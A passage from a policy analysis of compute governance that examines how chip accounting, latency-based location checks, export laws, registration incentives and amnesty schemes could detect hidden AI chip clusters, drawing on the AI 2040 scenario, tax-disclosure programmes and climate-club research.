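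Chip accounting has a great advantage over satellites because its sensitivity depends on the total number of missing chips, not on how they are arranged. If 200,000 chips are missing from the accounts, the gap is the same whether they went into one building or into 12,500 buildings with 16 chips each. A large state programme made up of small clusters is therefore still detectable, but an isolated owner with 16 chips is very hard to find.

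A simple calculation shows how hard. Suppose a verifier has a list of chips with their recorded addresses and visits some at random. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that n visits find at least one gap is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the listed chips are missing, about 300 random visits give a 95% chance of finding a gap. If only 16 of 20 million listed chips are missing, the same chance requires more than three million visits. A few hundred random inspections can therefore reveal that a country has lost track of 1% of its chips, but random inspection is impractical for finding two missing servers.

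Even an on-site inspection may not settle whether chips have been diverted. Epoch AI reports that one $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet the order's 2,400 chips still appear in Epoch AI's list of diverted chips. A smaller order might not have been inspected at all.

Remote checks could remove the need for most visits. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, several servers at known places send a message to a chip and measure how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the reply time sets a limit on distance:

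maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres from that server. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers narrows the area. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and protecting that key is the main security problem. The owner reveals only the chip's rough location, which is much less intrusive than admitting an inspector.

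A location check costs about the same per chip in a cluster of 16 as in one of 500,000. If the chips have the feature, it is one of the few methods that still work on small clusters. Sales records that follow each chip by serial number and well-placed informants also work at that scale. But a verifier who knows that a thousand chips are in one city would need other evidence to tell whether they are in a single cluster or a thousand separate workstations. Location checks also don't cover the millions of chips already sold without the feature, unless their makers can add it through software.

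### The state of practice at the end of 2026

The United States is close to requiring tracking of exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification. A House committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

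The amended text is looser. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it sets a one-year deadline and lets the department accept periodic on-site audits in place of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits, and inspectors learn less when they arrive on a known date.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent abroad have either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed officials who said that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package. The bill is not yet law, but enactment is likely because Congress has passed such a package every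 year for half a century.

The choice between those two options will determine how small a buyer the law can cover. Location signals could cover a buyer of eight chips as easily as a buyer of 80,000. Audits will probably concentrate on the largest customers, because auditors have to travel to each site. Either way, the law would apply to exports and transfers abroad, so it would not cover chips that never left the United States. The government would learn which country a covered chip was in, but it would not have a register of clusters.

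In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nobody put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account. Foster's side has some technical support. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia H100s using reply times, though this is far from showing that the checks would work on millions of chips whose owners may not cooperate.

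The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law opposes the bill, arguing that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Supporters reply that the bill demands much less than critics fear. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that rules out interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or a device that disables chips outside a set area. The clause answers the fear of remote shutdown, but it doesn't show that the location checks would be secure.

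On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Eastland also reports a Commerce Department rule from the same month that takes a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using large clusters abroad. The smuggling estimates exclude such clusters because the chips never enter China.

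For now, investigators mostly work case by case, which can be slow, as the Megaspeed inquiry shows. The Commerce Department detected suspicious activity through its monitoring in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June they visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today. The Justice Department then took over. In late 2026 prosecutors were still demanding information from Nvidia as a witness, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*, and they had not announced charges against Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of hardware, and an authority could not spend two years on each of several thousand owners of a few dozen chips.

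The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the government to build better verification tools before it needs them. Its 2026 report proposes that government and industry form a consortium to develop the technology, with test hardware, prize competitions and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide now work in the field, and considers even that count optimistic.

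IFP notes that this technology is useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It therefore recommends that American intelligence agencies learn to find foreign compute without the owner's help, through human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and accounting for the supply of chips. If governments want an agreement before the new technology is ready, IFP expects these agencies to do much of the verification. The images would work for large sites. For small clusters, IFP's recommendation that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau keep track of American chip sales matters more.

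## Whether a small hidden cluster matters

Even a well-run verification regime will probably miss some chips. How much that matters depends on which of two dangers a government is worried about. A hidden project poses a relative danger if it could overtake the developers who work in the open and give its owner the most capable AI. It poses an absolute danger if it could reach a fixed harmful capability, such as helping someone design a pathogen that could start an epidemic. A project that always stays five years behind the leaders poses no relative danger, but it could still pose an absolute one.

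Falling compute requirements mainly increase the absolute danger. Let H be the compute a hidden project can use in a year and F the compute of the leading open developer. If methods become g times as efficient each year and both have them, then after t years each can do what would have taken g^t times its compute with today's methods. The hidden project's position relative to the leader is:

(H × g^t) / (F × g^t) = H / F

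The gain from better methods cancels out. But a fixed capability that takes C0 operations today comes within the hidden project's reach when:

H × g^t ≥ C0

The leader's compute doesn't appear in this condition, and if methods keep improving, even a very small H eventually meets it.

The cancellation assumes that the leader keeps advancing. If a treaty stops open developers at an agreed level of capability, the hidden project only has to reach that level to catch up. Every improvement in methods then brings it closer, so the relative danger grows as the absolute danger does. Hidden chips are therefore a greater threat to proposals that combine verification with a pause than the ratio H / F indicates.

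### A quarter of one per cent

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a hidden project. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. They locate nearly all the world's AI chips, move them into data centres that both sides can inspect, make AI research public and together raise an agreed ceiling on AI capability.

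The scenario also models what happens if China cheats. It assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. That is somewhat less than the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to about 2.8 million H100e, including chips it rents abroad. Half a million is therefore a large but believable amount for a state to hide, and far beyond the reach of a private group.

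At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100e perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden stock could repeat that run in a month and cross the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP in six days.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of 200 million | FLOP in a year | Compared with a run of 5 × 10^26 |
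|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.00004% | 10^24 | 0.2% |
| 8,000 | 0.004% | 10^26 | 20% |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 times |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6.2 × 10^27 | 12 times |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.9 × 10^28 | 37 times |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3.5 × 10^28 | 70 times |

These totals assume that the whole stock works as one efficient cluster, which would be hard to arrange across several secret sites.

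If the largest open runs grow 4.1-fold a year from September 2025, they will reach about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP by 2029, nearly nine times what the hidden project can do in a year. The project would still be well ahead of the leaders of 2025. If a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is enough to produce a model that can help kill a great many people, the project can produce one.

The two dangers also move in opposite directions over time. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 200 million in 2029 means tenfold growth in about three years. If the total grew tenfold again by 2032, a hidden stock of fixed size would fall from 0.25% of it to 0.025%. Over the same three years, at g = 3, the hidden chips would become able to reach capabilities that would have taken 27 times as much compute with 2029 methods.

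### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports that the AI Futures Project team disagreed about hidden projects while writing the scenario and remains very uncertain about them. The team's best guesses are in a supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, which considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal and facing competent American enforcement. The team estimates, with 80% confidence, that this effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before accounting for later detection. The project in the scenario has a third of that.

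Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains this more plainly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments find 98.5% of existing chips. A rival that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. Since 1.5% is near the top of the supplement's range, the forecast doesn't seem to depend on a low estimate of the missing chips.

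It depends much more on a guess about research. The AI Futures Project thinks that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for other ratios, a project with 1/r of the leader's compute is slower by a factor of:

slowdown = r^0.78

| Leader's advantage in compute | Slowdown, central estimate | 80% range |
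|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 |
| 40 times | 18 times | 7 to 28 |
| 200 times | 62 times | 18 to 120 |

Suppose a hypothetical leading company with 20 million H100e for research could complete an intelligence explosion in one year. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e has a fortieth of that compute, so it would take about 18 years, or between 7 and 28 across the range. This is consistent with Alexander's "north of a decade". Extending the estimate from a factor of 10 to a factor of 40 adds uncertainty that the range doesn't include. The team says most of its own uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

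The deal is also designed to slow the hidden project. Hidden projects can learn about better methods but don't gain from open developers' extra chips, so the plan restrains new methods and lets open developers advance mainly through larger training runs. This restraint matters most in the mid-2030s, when the plan has open developers pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model at that level takes 10^29 FLOP to train when the pause begins. The hidden project would need a 16-fold gain in efficiency to train one in a year. That gain takes 1.2 years at g = 10, 2.5 years at g = 3 and almost seven years at g = 1.5. The safety of a pause lasting several years therefore depends on how well the plan controls research, unless inspectors find the project first.

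In replies to readers, the authors say someone would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e, although they aren't certain. They are more confident that by 2040 new tools would rule out such a project. They have in mind lie detectors and AI auditors that could examine a site without revealing its legitimate secrets, both of which the AI Futures Project lists among the technologies it wants to speed up. If chips wear out in about five years and the two governments control the supply of new ones, a project that needs more than a decade will also lose most of its chips before it finishes.

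### Experiments, staff and other people's research

In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the hidden project spent nine-tenths of its compute on experiments and on running its models, it would have about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year for final runs, slightly more than the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates of September 2025. Having only a tenth of its compute for final runs would be a severe handicap for a project trying to invent something new, but a much smaller one for a project repeating an old run from a published recipe.

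The need for secrecy also limits how many people a hidden project can involve, because each person who knows the secret may reveal it. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the risk of a leak rises with the importance of what they know. AI that can do research would weaken this limit. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that such AI would let a secret project run with fewer people than Google's Dragonfly and Maven projects needed. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, Maven was work on drone footage for the Pentagon, and news of both leaked. But automated researchers would use some of the project's scarce chips, so replacing staff with AI would leave less compute for training.

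Other people's research can make up for some of these shortages. The scenario requires companies to publish all their AI research, which lets governments see what is coming but also informs anyone who is cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with continual learning, a technique that lets a model keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. In the scenario's words, this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten each other and agree to ban the technique, but by then companies all over the world have noticed the first results.

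Theft would help a hidden project even more than published research, because the project could use all its chips to run a stolen model. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project assumes that the governments become confident in their defences against such theft and resume larger training runs in January 2030. The team says the governments could keep these runs paused for longer if they weren't confident, but the plan partly depends on their eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. The team also wants better ways to limit how much a hidden project could gain by distillation from models that anyone can use.

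### The case for a cheap new method

Some critics think counting chips will fail because a new method will make most of the chips unnecessary. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter predicts that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that gives superhuman abilities on modest hardware. Very small clusters would then be dangerous, and the difference between 0.25% and 1.5% of the world's chips would hardly matter. Alexander accepts a version of this argument. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, two rivals who distrust each other can no longer make a deal, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

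People usually cite the human brain as the reason to take the possibility seriously. A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. At that rate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first 20 years, which is below the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI treaty draft would ban a training run. Sixteen H100s could do as much in about three years. The comparison is shaky because estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude, evolution did much of the preparation, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent program. The brain is a reason to think that AI could learn with far less compute, but it doesn't show when anyone will achieve this.

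Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small laboratories gain little from that progress. Gundlach's team found something close to this for 2012 to 2023. But the finding covers improvements to known kinds of neural network, and the critics expect a different kind of method. The finding also offers little reassurance about a hidden project with 500,000 H100e, which is large enough to benefit from methods that work only at scale.

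The critics want governments to restrict what researchers may publish, but that would slow private groups more than states. As one participant in the discussion pointed out, if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient method and either could use it in secret.

A different proposal, which one participant calls "Plan A*", would restrict the supply of chips and let research continue more slowly. Its supporter thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It addresses the objection that the original plan fills the world with chips that could suddenly become dangerous after a breakthrough or the collapse of the deal. But with fewer chips overall, hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. If open developers had only two million H100e for research, a hidden stock of 500,000 would be a quarter as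 large as theirs, and a project too small to compete under the original plan would be a serious competitor.

### Doubts about detection and hopes for defence

In a reply to comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compares the scenario with nuclear deterrence. A government can detect missiles in the air by radar, but a panel of experts would have to judge whether an AI project has become dangerous, and they would probably disagree. The comparison is about when governments would act on a threat, but the same difficulty affects the supplement's estimate of how many chips China could divert without giving "unambiguous evidence". In practice, the evidence is more likely to be ambiguous. An intelligence agency might have two defectors' stories and a gap in the sales records, and its government would have to decide whether that was enough to end the deal.

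*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, but that some other AI activities would be harder to verify. This is encouraging for the 98.5% of chips whose location governments would know, but it does not establish how likely governments would be to find the rest.

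The defences that Pilz and colleagues hope leading developers will build must be ready before a hidden project catches up. Given the nearly ninefold difference in compute calculated above, the hidden project would need two years to match the open leaders' 2029 model at g = 3, and 11 months at g = 10. Faster progress in methods therefore leaves less time to build those defences, even though it doesn't change the ratio H / F.

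These defences are still mainly an intention. The AI Futures Project imagines a budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s for protection against biological attacks, hacking, manipulation and other threats, but it has not yet worked out how to spend the money. It also has not settled whether the deal should ban AI-designed superweapons. A ban would let a cheat gain a military advantage by building them in secret, while allowing them could start an arms race.

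The paper makes a good case that a project with 0.25% of the world's chips would not overtake open developers who keep advancing. The case is weaker if those developers pause. The paper has no comparable argument about dangers that depend on a model's absolute capabilities, because the hidden project already has more than enough compute to repeat a 2025 training run.

### Evidence that would change the estimates

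Experiments could test how much a shortage of compute slows research. Several equally skilled teams, of people or of AI systems, could work on the same training problem with different amounts of compute. If a team with a fortieth of the compute made progress 18 times more slowly, the supplement's forecast would look sound. If it was only twice as slow, an intelligence explosion that took a leading company one year would take the hidden project two years, rather than the decade or more that the forecast implies. Researchers could also repeat the experiments of Gundlach's team at 10^22 FLOP or more, where compute savings matter to a regulator. A new method that worked as well in small runs as in large ones would support the critics who expect training to need little compute.

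The error in the world's chip accounts is the useful number for judging detection. To notice that 0.25% of a stock of 20 million H100e was missing, a verifier would have to account for all but 50,000. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million, about 26 times as much. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' records should do far better than outside researchers, and a trial inventory in one cooperative country would show how much better. Until someone runs that trial, the 98.5% figure is a forecast about an inspection system that doesn't exist yet.

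Whether the argument about defences holds depends on the kind of harm, because a defence has to come into wide use within the lead that open developers have over a hidden project. A software company can send out a repair within days of learning about a flaw, so a lead of 11 months might be enough against hacking. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, so the same lead could easily be too short.

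## When registering is worth more than staying out

Inspectors have fewer hidden clusters to look for if owners register willingly. Whether a developer does so depends on what it expects to gain and lose from each choice. It registers its chips if:

b − c − l ≥ v − pF

The left side is the value of registering, where b is the benefit of joining, c is the cost of compliance, such as staff time for forms and inspections, and l is the expected loss from disclosure, such as when a competitor learns the developer's plans. The right side is the value of staying out, where v is the value of operating unregistered, p is the chance that the authority detects the cluster, and F is the penalty. v includes only what the developer would give up by registering, so it excludes income the developer would earn either way. It also excludes the benefits of avoiding paperwork and keeping plans secret, because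 c and l already account for them.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest benefit that will persuade the developer:

b ≥ v + c + l − pF

In this invented example, c = 2, l = 5, v = 20 and F = 100, where one unit is 1% of the developer's yearly budget. The first three terms add up to 27, so the developer registers without any benefit if the expected penalty exceeds 27, which happens when the chance of detection is above 0.27. If the chance is 0.05, the expected penalty is 5 and the regime must offer a benefit of at least 22. If the chance is 0.3, the expected penalty is 30 and no benefit is needed.

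A real penalty may be far smaller. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose AI models. For a large company whose budget is about equal to its turnover, the maximum fine would make F equal to 3. The required benefit would then be 24 even if detection were certain, unless the authority could also impose a worse penalty, such as an order to withdraw a product.

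### What counts as independent value

The independent value of participation is what a cluster owner would gain from joining a regime even if no one else joined, staying out carried no penalty and joining brought no payment. A security review that finds a weakness the owner would otherwise have missed has this kind of value.

Avoiding a fine should not be added to b, because the formula already counts it in pF. A subsidy doesn't depend on other members, but it lasts only as long as the authority keeps paying. Some free services are effectively subsidies. If the owner could have bought the same security review elsewhere for 3 units, the authority has in effect given it 3 units, and only any value beyond that is independent.

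Club benefits depend on how many others belong. A certificate that members accept from one another, for example, is useless to a lone member. Suppose that a regime offers 6 units of independent value, a subsidy of 4 and a club benefit of 0.2 for each other member:

b = 6 + 4 + 0.2 × number of other members

A developer that needs 22 units will join once there are 60 other members. If everyone needs 22, nobody will join an empty regime, although members would stay in a regime that already had more than 60. The authority could solve this problem by persuading many owners to join at once. If membership had 22 units of independent value, the first owner would gain by joining alone, so the authority wouldn't need to do this.

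### Why a lower threshold raises the required benefit

A lower cluster threshold brings in smaller operators, which are harder to persuade. Small clusters are harder to detect, so p falls. Much of the compliance cost is also fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small budget. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, c is 2 for a developer with a yearly budget of $10 million and 20 for one with $1 million.

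| Operator, with v = 20, l = 5 and F = 100 | p | c | Benefit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and easy to detect | 0.3 | 2 | None |
| Large and hard to detect | 0.05 | 2 | 22 |
| Small and hard to detect | 0.05 | 20 | 40 |

These figures are invented, and registering would cost small operators much less if the regime required only a one-page form. But small clusters would be just as hard to find.

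A larger penalty could in theory make up for the lower chance of detection. For the small operator in the table to register without any benefit from doing so, the penalty F would have to be 900, or nine years of its budget. The operator couldn't pay that much, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt an owner, raising it adds little deterrence. A government could threaten prison instead, but it would then need a reliable way to tell concealment from an honest mistake.

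Better training methods also increase v for anyone who wants to build a forbidden model, because the same hidden chips can produce a more capable one. Falling compute requirements can therefore raise the benefit an operator needs from registering, even if its size and chance of detection stay the same.

### Three developers with different reasons

Some owners are unregistered because they don't know they have to register. A university laboratory that bought two servers before the threshold fell may never have weighed p against F. It gains nothing from staying out, so v is zero, and it will probably register if someone tells it about the rule and the form is short.

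A commercially secretive developer knows the rule and has no forbidden plans, so its v is also zero, but its l is high because it fears that a register will reveal its capacity to rivals. Protecting its data better can persuade it to register as effectively as offering a larger benefit, since lowering l by one unit has the same effect as raising b by one unit.

The developer set on building a prohibited model would have to give up the project to comply. If it values the model at several times its yearly budget, no benefit a regime could plausibly offer will make registering worthwhile. The table gives invented values for all three, with F at 100.

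| Developer | v | c | l | Benefit required at p = 0.05 | Benefit required at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, once informed | 0 | 2 | 1 | None | None |
| Commercially secretive | 0 | 2 | 15 | 12 | None |
| Set on a prohibited model | 500 | 2 | 5 | 502 | 477 |

An obvious objection is that incentives attract everyone except the developer that matters most. But persuading the harmless owners makes the dangerous one easier to find. Suppose that there are 1,000 unregistered clusters, of which 10 are dangerous, and that 90% of the 990 harmless ones register. That leaves 99 harmless clusters and 10 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share rises from 1% to about 9%. In general, for D dangerous clusters and H harmless ones, of which a share r registers:

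dangerous share = D / (D + H × (1 − r))

Now suppose the authority has a list of possible sites, perhaps from sales records, and can make 50 random visits a year to those that haven't registered.

| Harmless clusters that register | Clusters left outside | Dangerous share | Chance of a visit within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 505 | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 109 | 9% | 46% |
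| 99% | 20 | 50% | 100% |

As more owners register, the same number of inspectors can visit a larger share of the clusters that remain outside. If a visit always reveals the truth, a 46% chance of a visit each year gives the authority an 84% chance of finding a given dangerous cluster within three years, compared with 14% when the yearly chance is 5%. The secretive developer in the previous table needs no benefit to register once p reaches 0.17, which happens when fewer than about 295 clusters remain outside. If benefits bring in the first 700 or so owners, the risk of a visit can therefore persuade many of the rest.

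This works only if the authority has a list of where the remaining clusters are. Without one, inspectors can't act on the higher share of dangerous clusters. A dangerous developer might also register and use the declared chips for a forbidden run. If 5 of the 10 dangerous developers did so, only 5 of the 104 clusters left outside would be dangerous. To catch the other 5, the authority would need to check how registered chips are used.

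### What people with hidden bank accounts did

A new register has to deal with owners who are already in breach, and letting them report themselves may be one way to do it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of finding violators, and those who report face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

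Someone who has completed an offence and faces a probability p = 0.05 of paying a penalty F = 100 expects to lose 5. If the authority accepts a payment of 5 from anyone who confesses, a cautious offender will prefer it to a small risk of losing 100. Breaking the law still costs 5 on average, so the offer doesn't make violations more attractive.

An undeclared cluster is harder to bring in, because its owner also gives up a continuing advantage. If R is the fee for late registration, the most the authority can charge is:

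R = pF + b − v − c − l

With the opening example's values and no benefit, that is 3 units at a detection chance of 0.3. At 0.05 it is −22, so the authority would have to pay the owner. An amnesty therefore works best where detection is already fairly likely or the owner gains little from staying out.

The United States made such an offer to people with undeclared foreign bank accounts. After a former employee revealed that the Swiss bank UBS had helped Americans evade tax, the bank paid $780 million in 2009 to settle a criminal case. It also agreed to reveal the names of 4,450 of its roughly 52,000 American customers. That March, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened a disclosure programme. Participants escaped prosecution by paying six years of back taxes with interest, a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax and another of 20% of the value of their assets abroad.

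*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates from tax records that the whole enforcement campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most did so outside the official programmes and never admitted a past offence. According to an earlier version of the paper, about 105,000 people reported a foreign account for the first time in 2009, up from 45,000 a year before, but only about 15,000 of them used the programme. Some of the others had probably just learned of the duty to report, but the group's declared investment income rose after they first reported, which suggests that many had been hiding money.

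The choice between the programme and a quiet disclosure fits the inequality. People with large accounts, who risked heavier charges, were more likely to enter the programme, as were those with accounts in Switzerland, where detection had become more likely. The only benefit the IRS offered them was relief from a worse penalty. A credible rise in the chance of detection was evidently enough to make many of them enter.

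The IRS offered a separate, simpler procedure to people who might not have known about their obligations. According to its *Offshore Voluntary Compliance Efforts Top $10 Billion* (2016), 55,800 people in the main programme had paid $9.9 billion since 2009, or about $177,000 each, while 48,000 people using the simpler procedure had paid about $450 million, or $9,400 each. When the IRS (2018) announced that it would close the main programme, it reported that about 65,000 people had used the simpler procedure and 56,000 the main programme by March 2018. A compute register could make the same distinction by offering a short form and no fine to owners who didn't know about the rule, and reserving a fuller inquiry for those who concealed their chips.

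These results also show how much a disclosure campaign can miss. Johannesen's team cites an estimate that American households held about $1,000 billion offshore, of which the $100 billion disclosed was about a tenth. If only 10% of the harmless clusters in the screening example registered, the dangerous share of the unregistered clusters would rise from 1% to 1.1%. The registration rate for harmless clusters may be higher than that, because many account holders saved tax by staying silent, while the owner of a harmless cluster may gain nothing from it.

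Other research that Johannesen's team reviews found that some account owners responded by moving money to uncooperative tax havens or adding anonymous shell companies. One study attributed a rise in American-owned offshore deposits in 2009 to the disclosure programme. People may be readier to break a rule if they expect lenient treatment later, so an authority that offers an amnesty for old chips should say clearly that later purchases don't qualify.

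Banks now do much of the detection. The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) reports that countries exchanged information on more than 171 million accounts in 2024, with nearly €13 trillion in assets. Chip makers and cloud companies could play a similar role for a compute register, because they know who buys or rents chips. But unlike a bank, which has records of the money in its accounts, a chip seller can lose track of a chip once it is resold.

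Disclosures through the main American programme fell from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017. The IRS linked its closure of the programme to better reporting by third parties and greater awareness of the rules. Disclosures may also have fallen because most of those willing to come forward had already done so. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much each explanation contributed, and a compute authority would have the same difficulty explaining a slowdown in registrations after a few years.

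### When the benefit depends on other members

States can't fine one another as a tax authority fines a citizen, so treaties need another way to attract members. Economists call a voluntary group that shares the costs and benefits of something a club. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful one: there is a resource to share, each member gains from membership even after paying dues, members can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave.

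Nordhaus modelled a climate agreement among 15 regions in which members maintain a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. When the tariff was zero, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices he tested. Each region would pay the full cost of its own emissions cuts while most of the benefit went to others, so it did better by staying out.

He illustrates this with the United States, assuming a carbon price of $25 a ton and a club of all the other high-income countries.

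| Billions of dollars a year | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion more to the United States. Only $15.6 billion of that comes from avoiding the trade loss it would suffer as an outsider. The other $36.7 billion is what it would gain as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside, and that gain shrinks as those countries join.

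The club can also fail by demanding too much. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, most countries preferred to pay the tariff rather than join, and tariffs from the few remaining members did outsiders little harm. A verification regime with heavy compliance costs could fail in the same way. The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate with their own tariffs, which makes clubs look more effective.

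Nordhaus's result applies to AI chips only if countries gain as little from acting alone as they do in his model. A country that registered its chips might learn where its own computing power was and who controlled it, even if no other country did the same. If that knowledge outweighed the burden of registering, the country would have no reason to wait for others. The usual incentives in climate policy don't offer this kind of independent value. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies*, a review, mentions preferential trade, financial support, shared technology and restrictions on non-members, which are club benefits, subsidies and penalties.

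Other models suggest offering rewards before penalties. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards matter most while few participants cooperate. Where both are needed, the best policy starts with rewards alone and switches to penalties once cooperation reaches a certain level. The screening example supports the same order for a practical reason: inspectors who can visit 50 clusters a year are a far greater threat to a group of 100 than to a group of 1,000. Penalties are very difficult to apply in international agreements, according to the paper, so the switch to them may never happen.

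*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes using refunds to keep countries in a treaty. It also points out that a treaty has to give countries reasons to join, stay and comply. The inequality at the start of this section covers only joining, so a state that values membership could easily satisfy it while secretly breaking the rules.

### The price of being seen

For an owner with no forbidden plans, disclosure may be the largest drawback of joining. The owner can estimate what forms and inspections will cost, but can't easily predict what a rival will learn from the information it hands over. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that in arms control, states need information to confirm that others comply, but a rival can use the same information to gain a military advantage. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

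*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), published in the defence journal *War on the Rocks*, applies this argument to AI. It begins with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered assurance, but also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

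How much an inspection exposes depends on what else happens at the site. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks it may see valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. A large AI cluster shares features with both, because it is an industrial site that outsiders can see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military.

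A monitor checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what work they did. Daley argues that the answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of brief reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a cautious owner has to include those later inferences in l.

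An owner that worries about spying reveals less, which leaves the other side less certain that the owner is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that instruments alone never determine how much checking is enough. Politicians have to decide how much risk of cheating they will accept, and some will treat any imaginable evasion as proof that no agreement can work.

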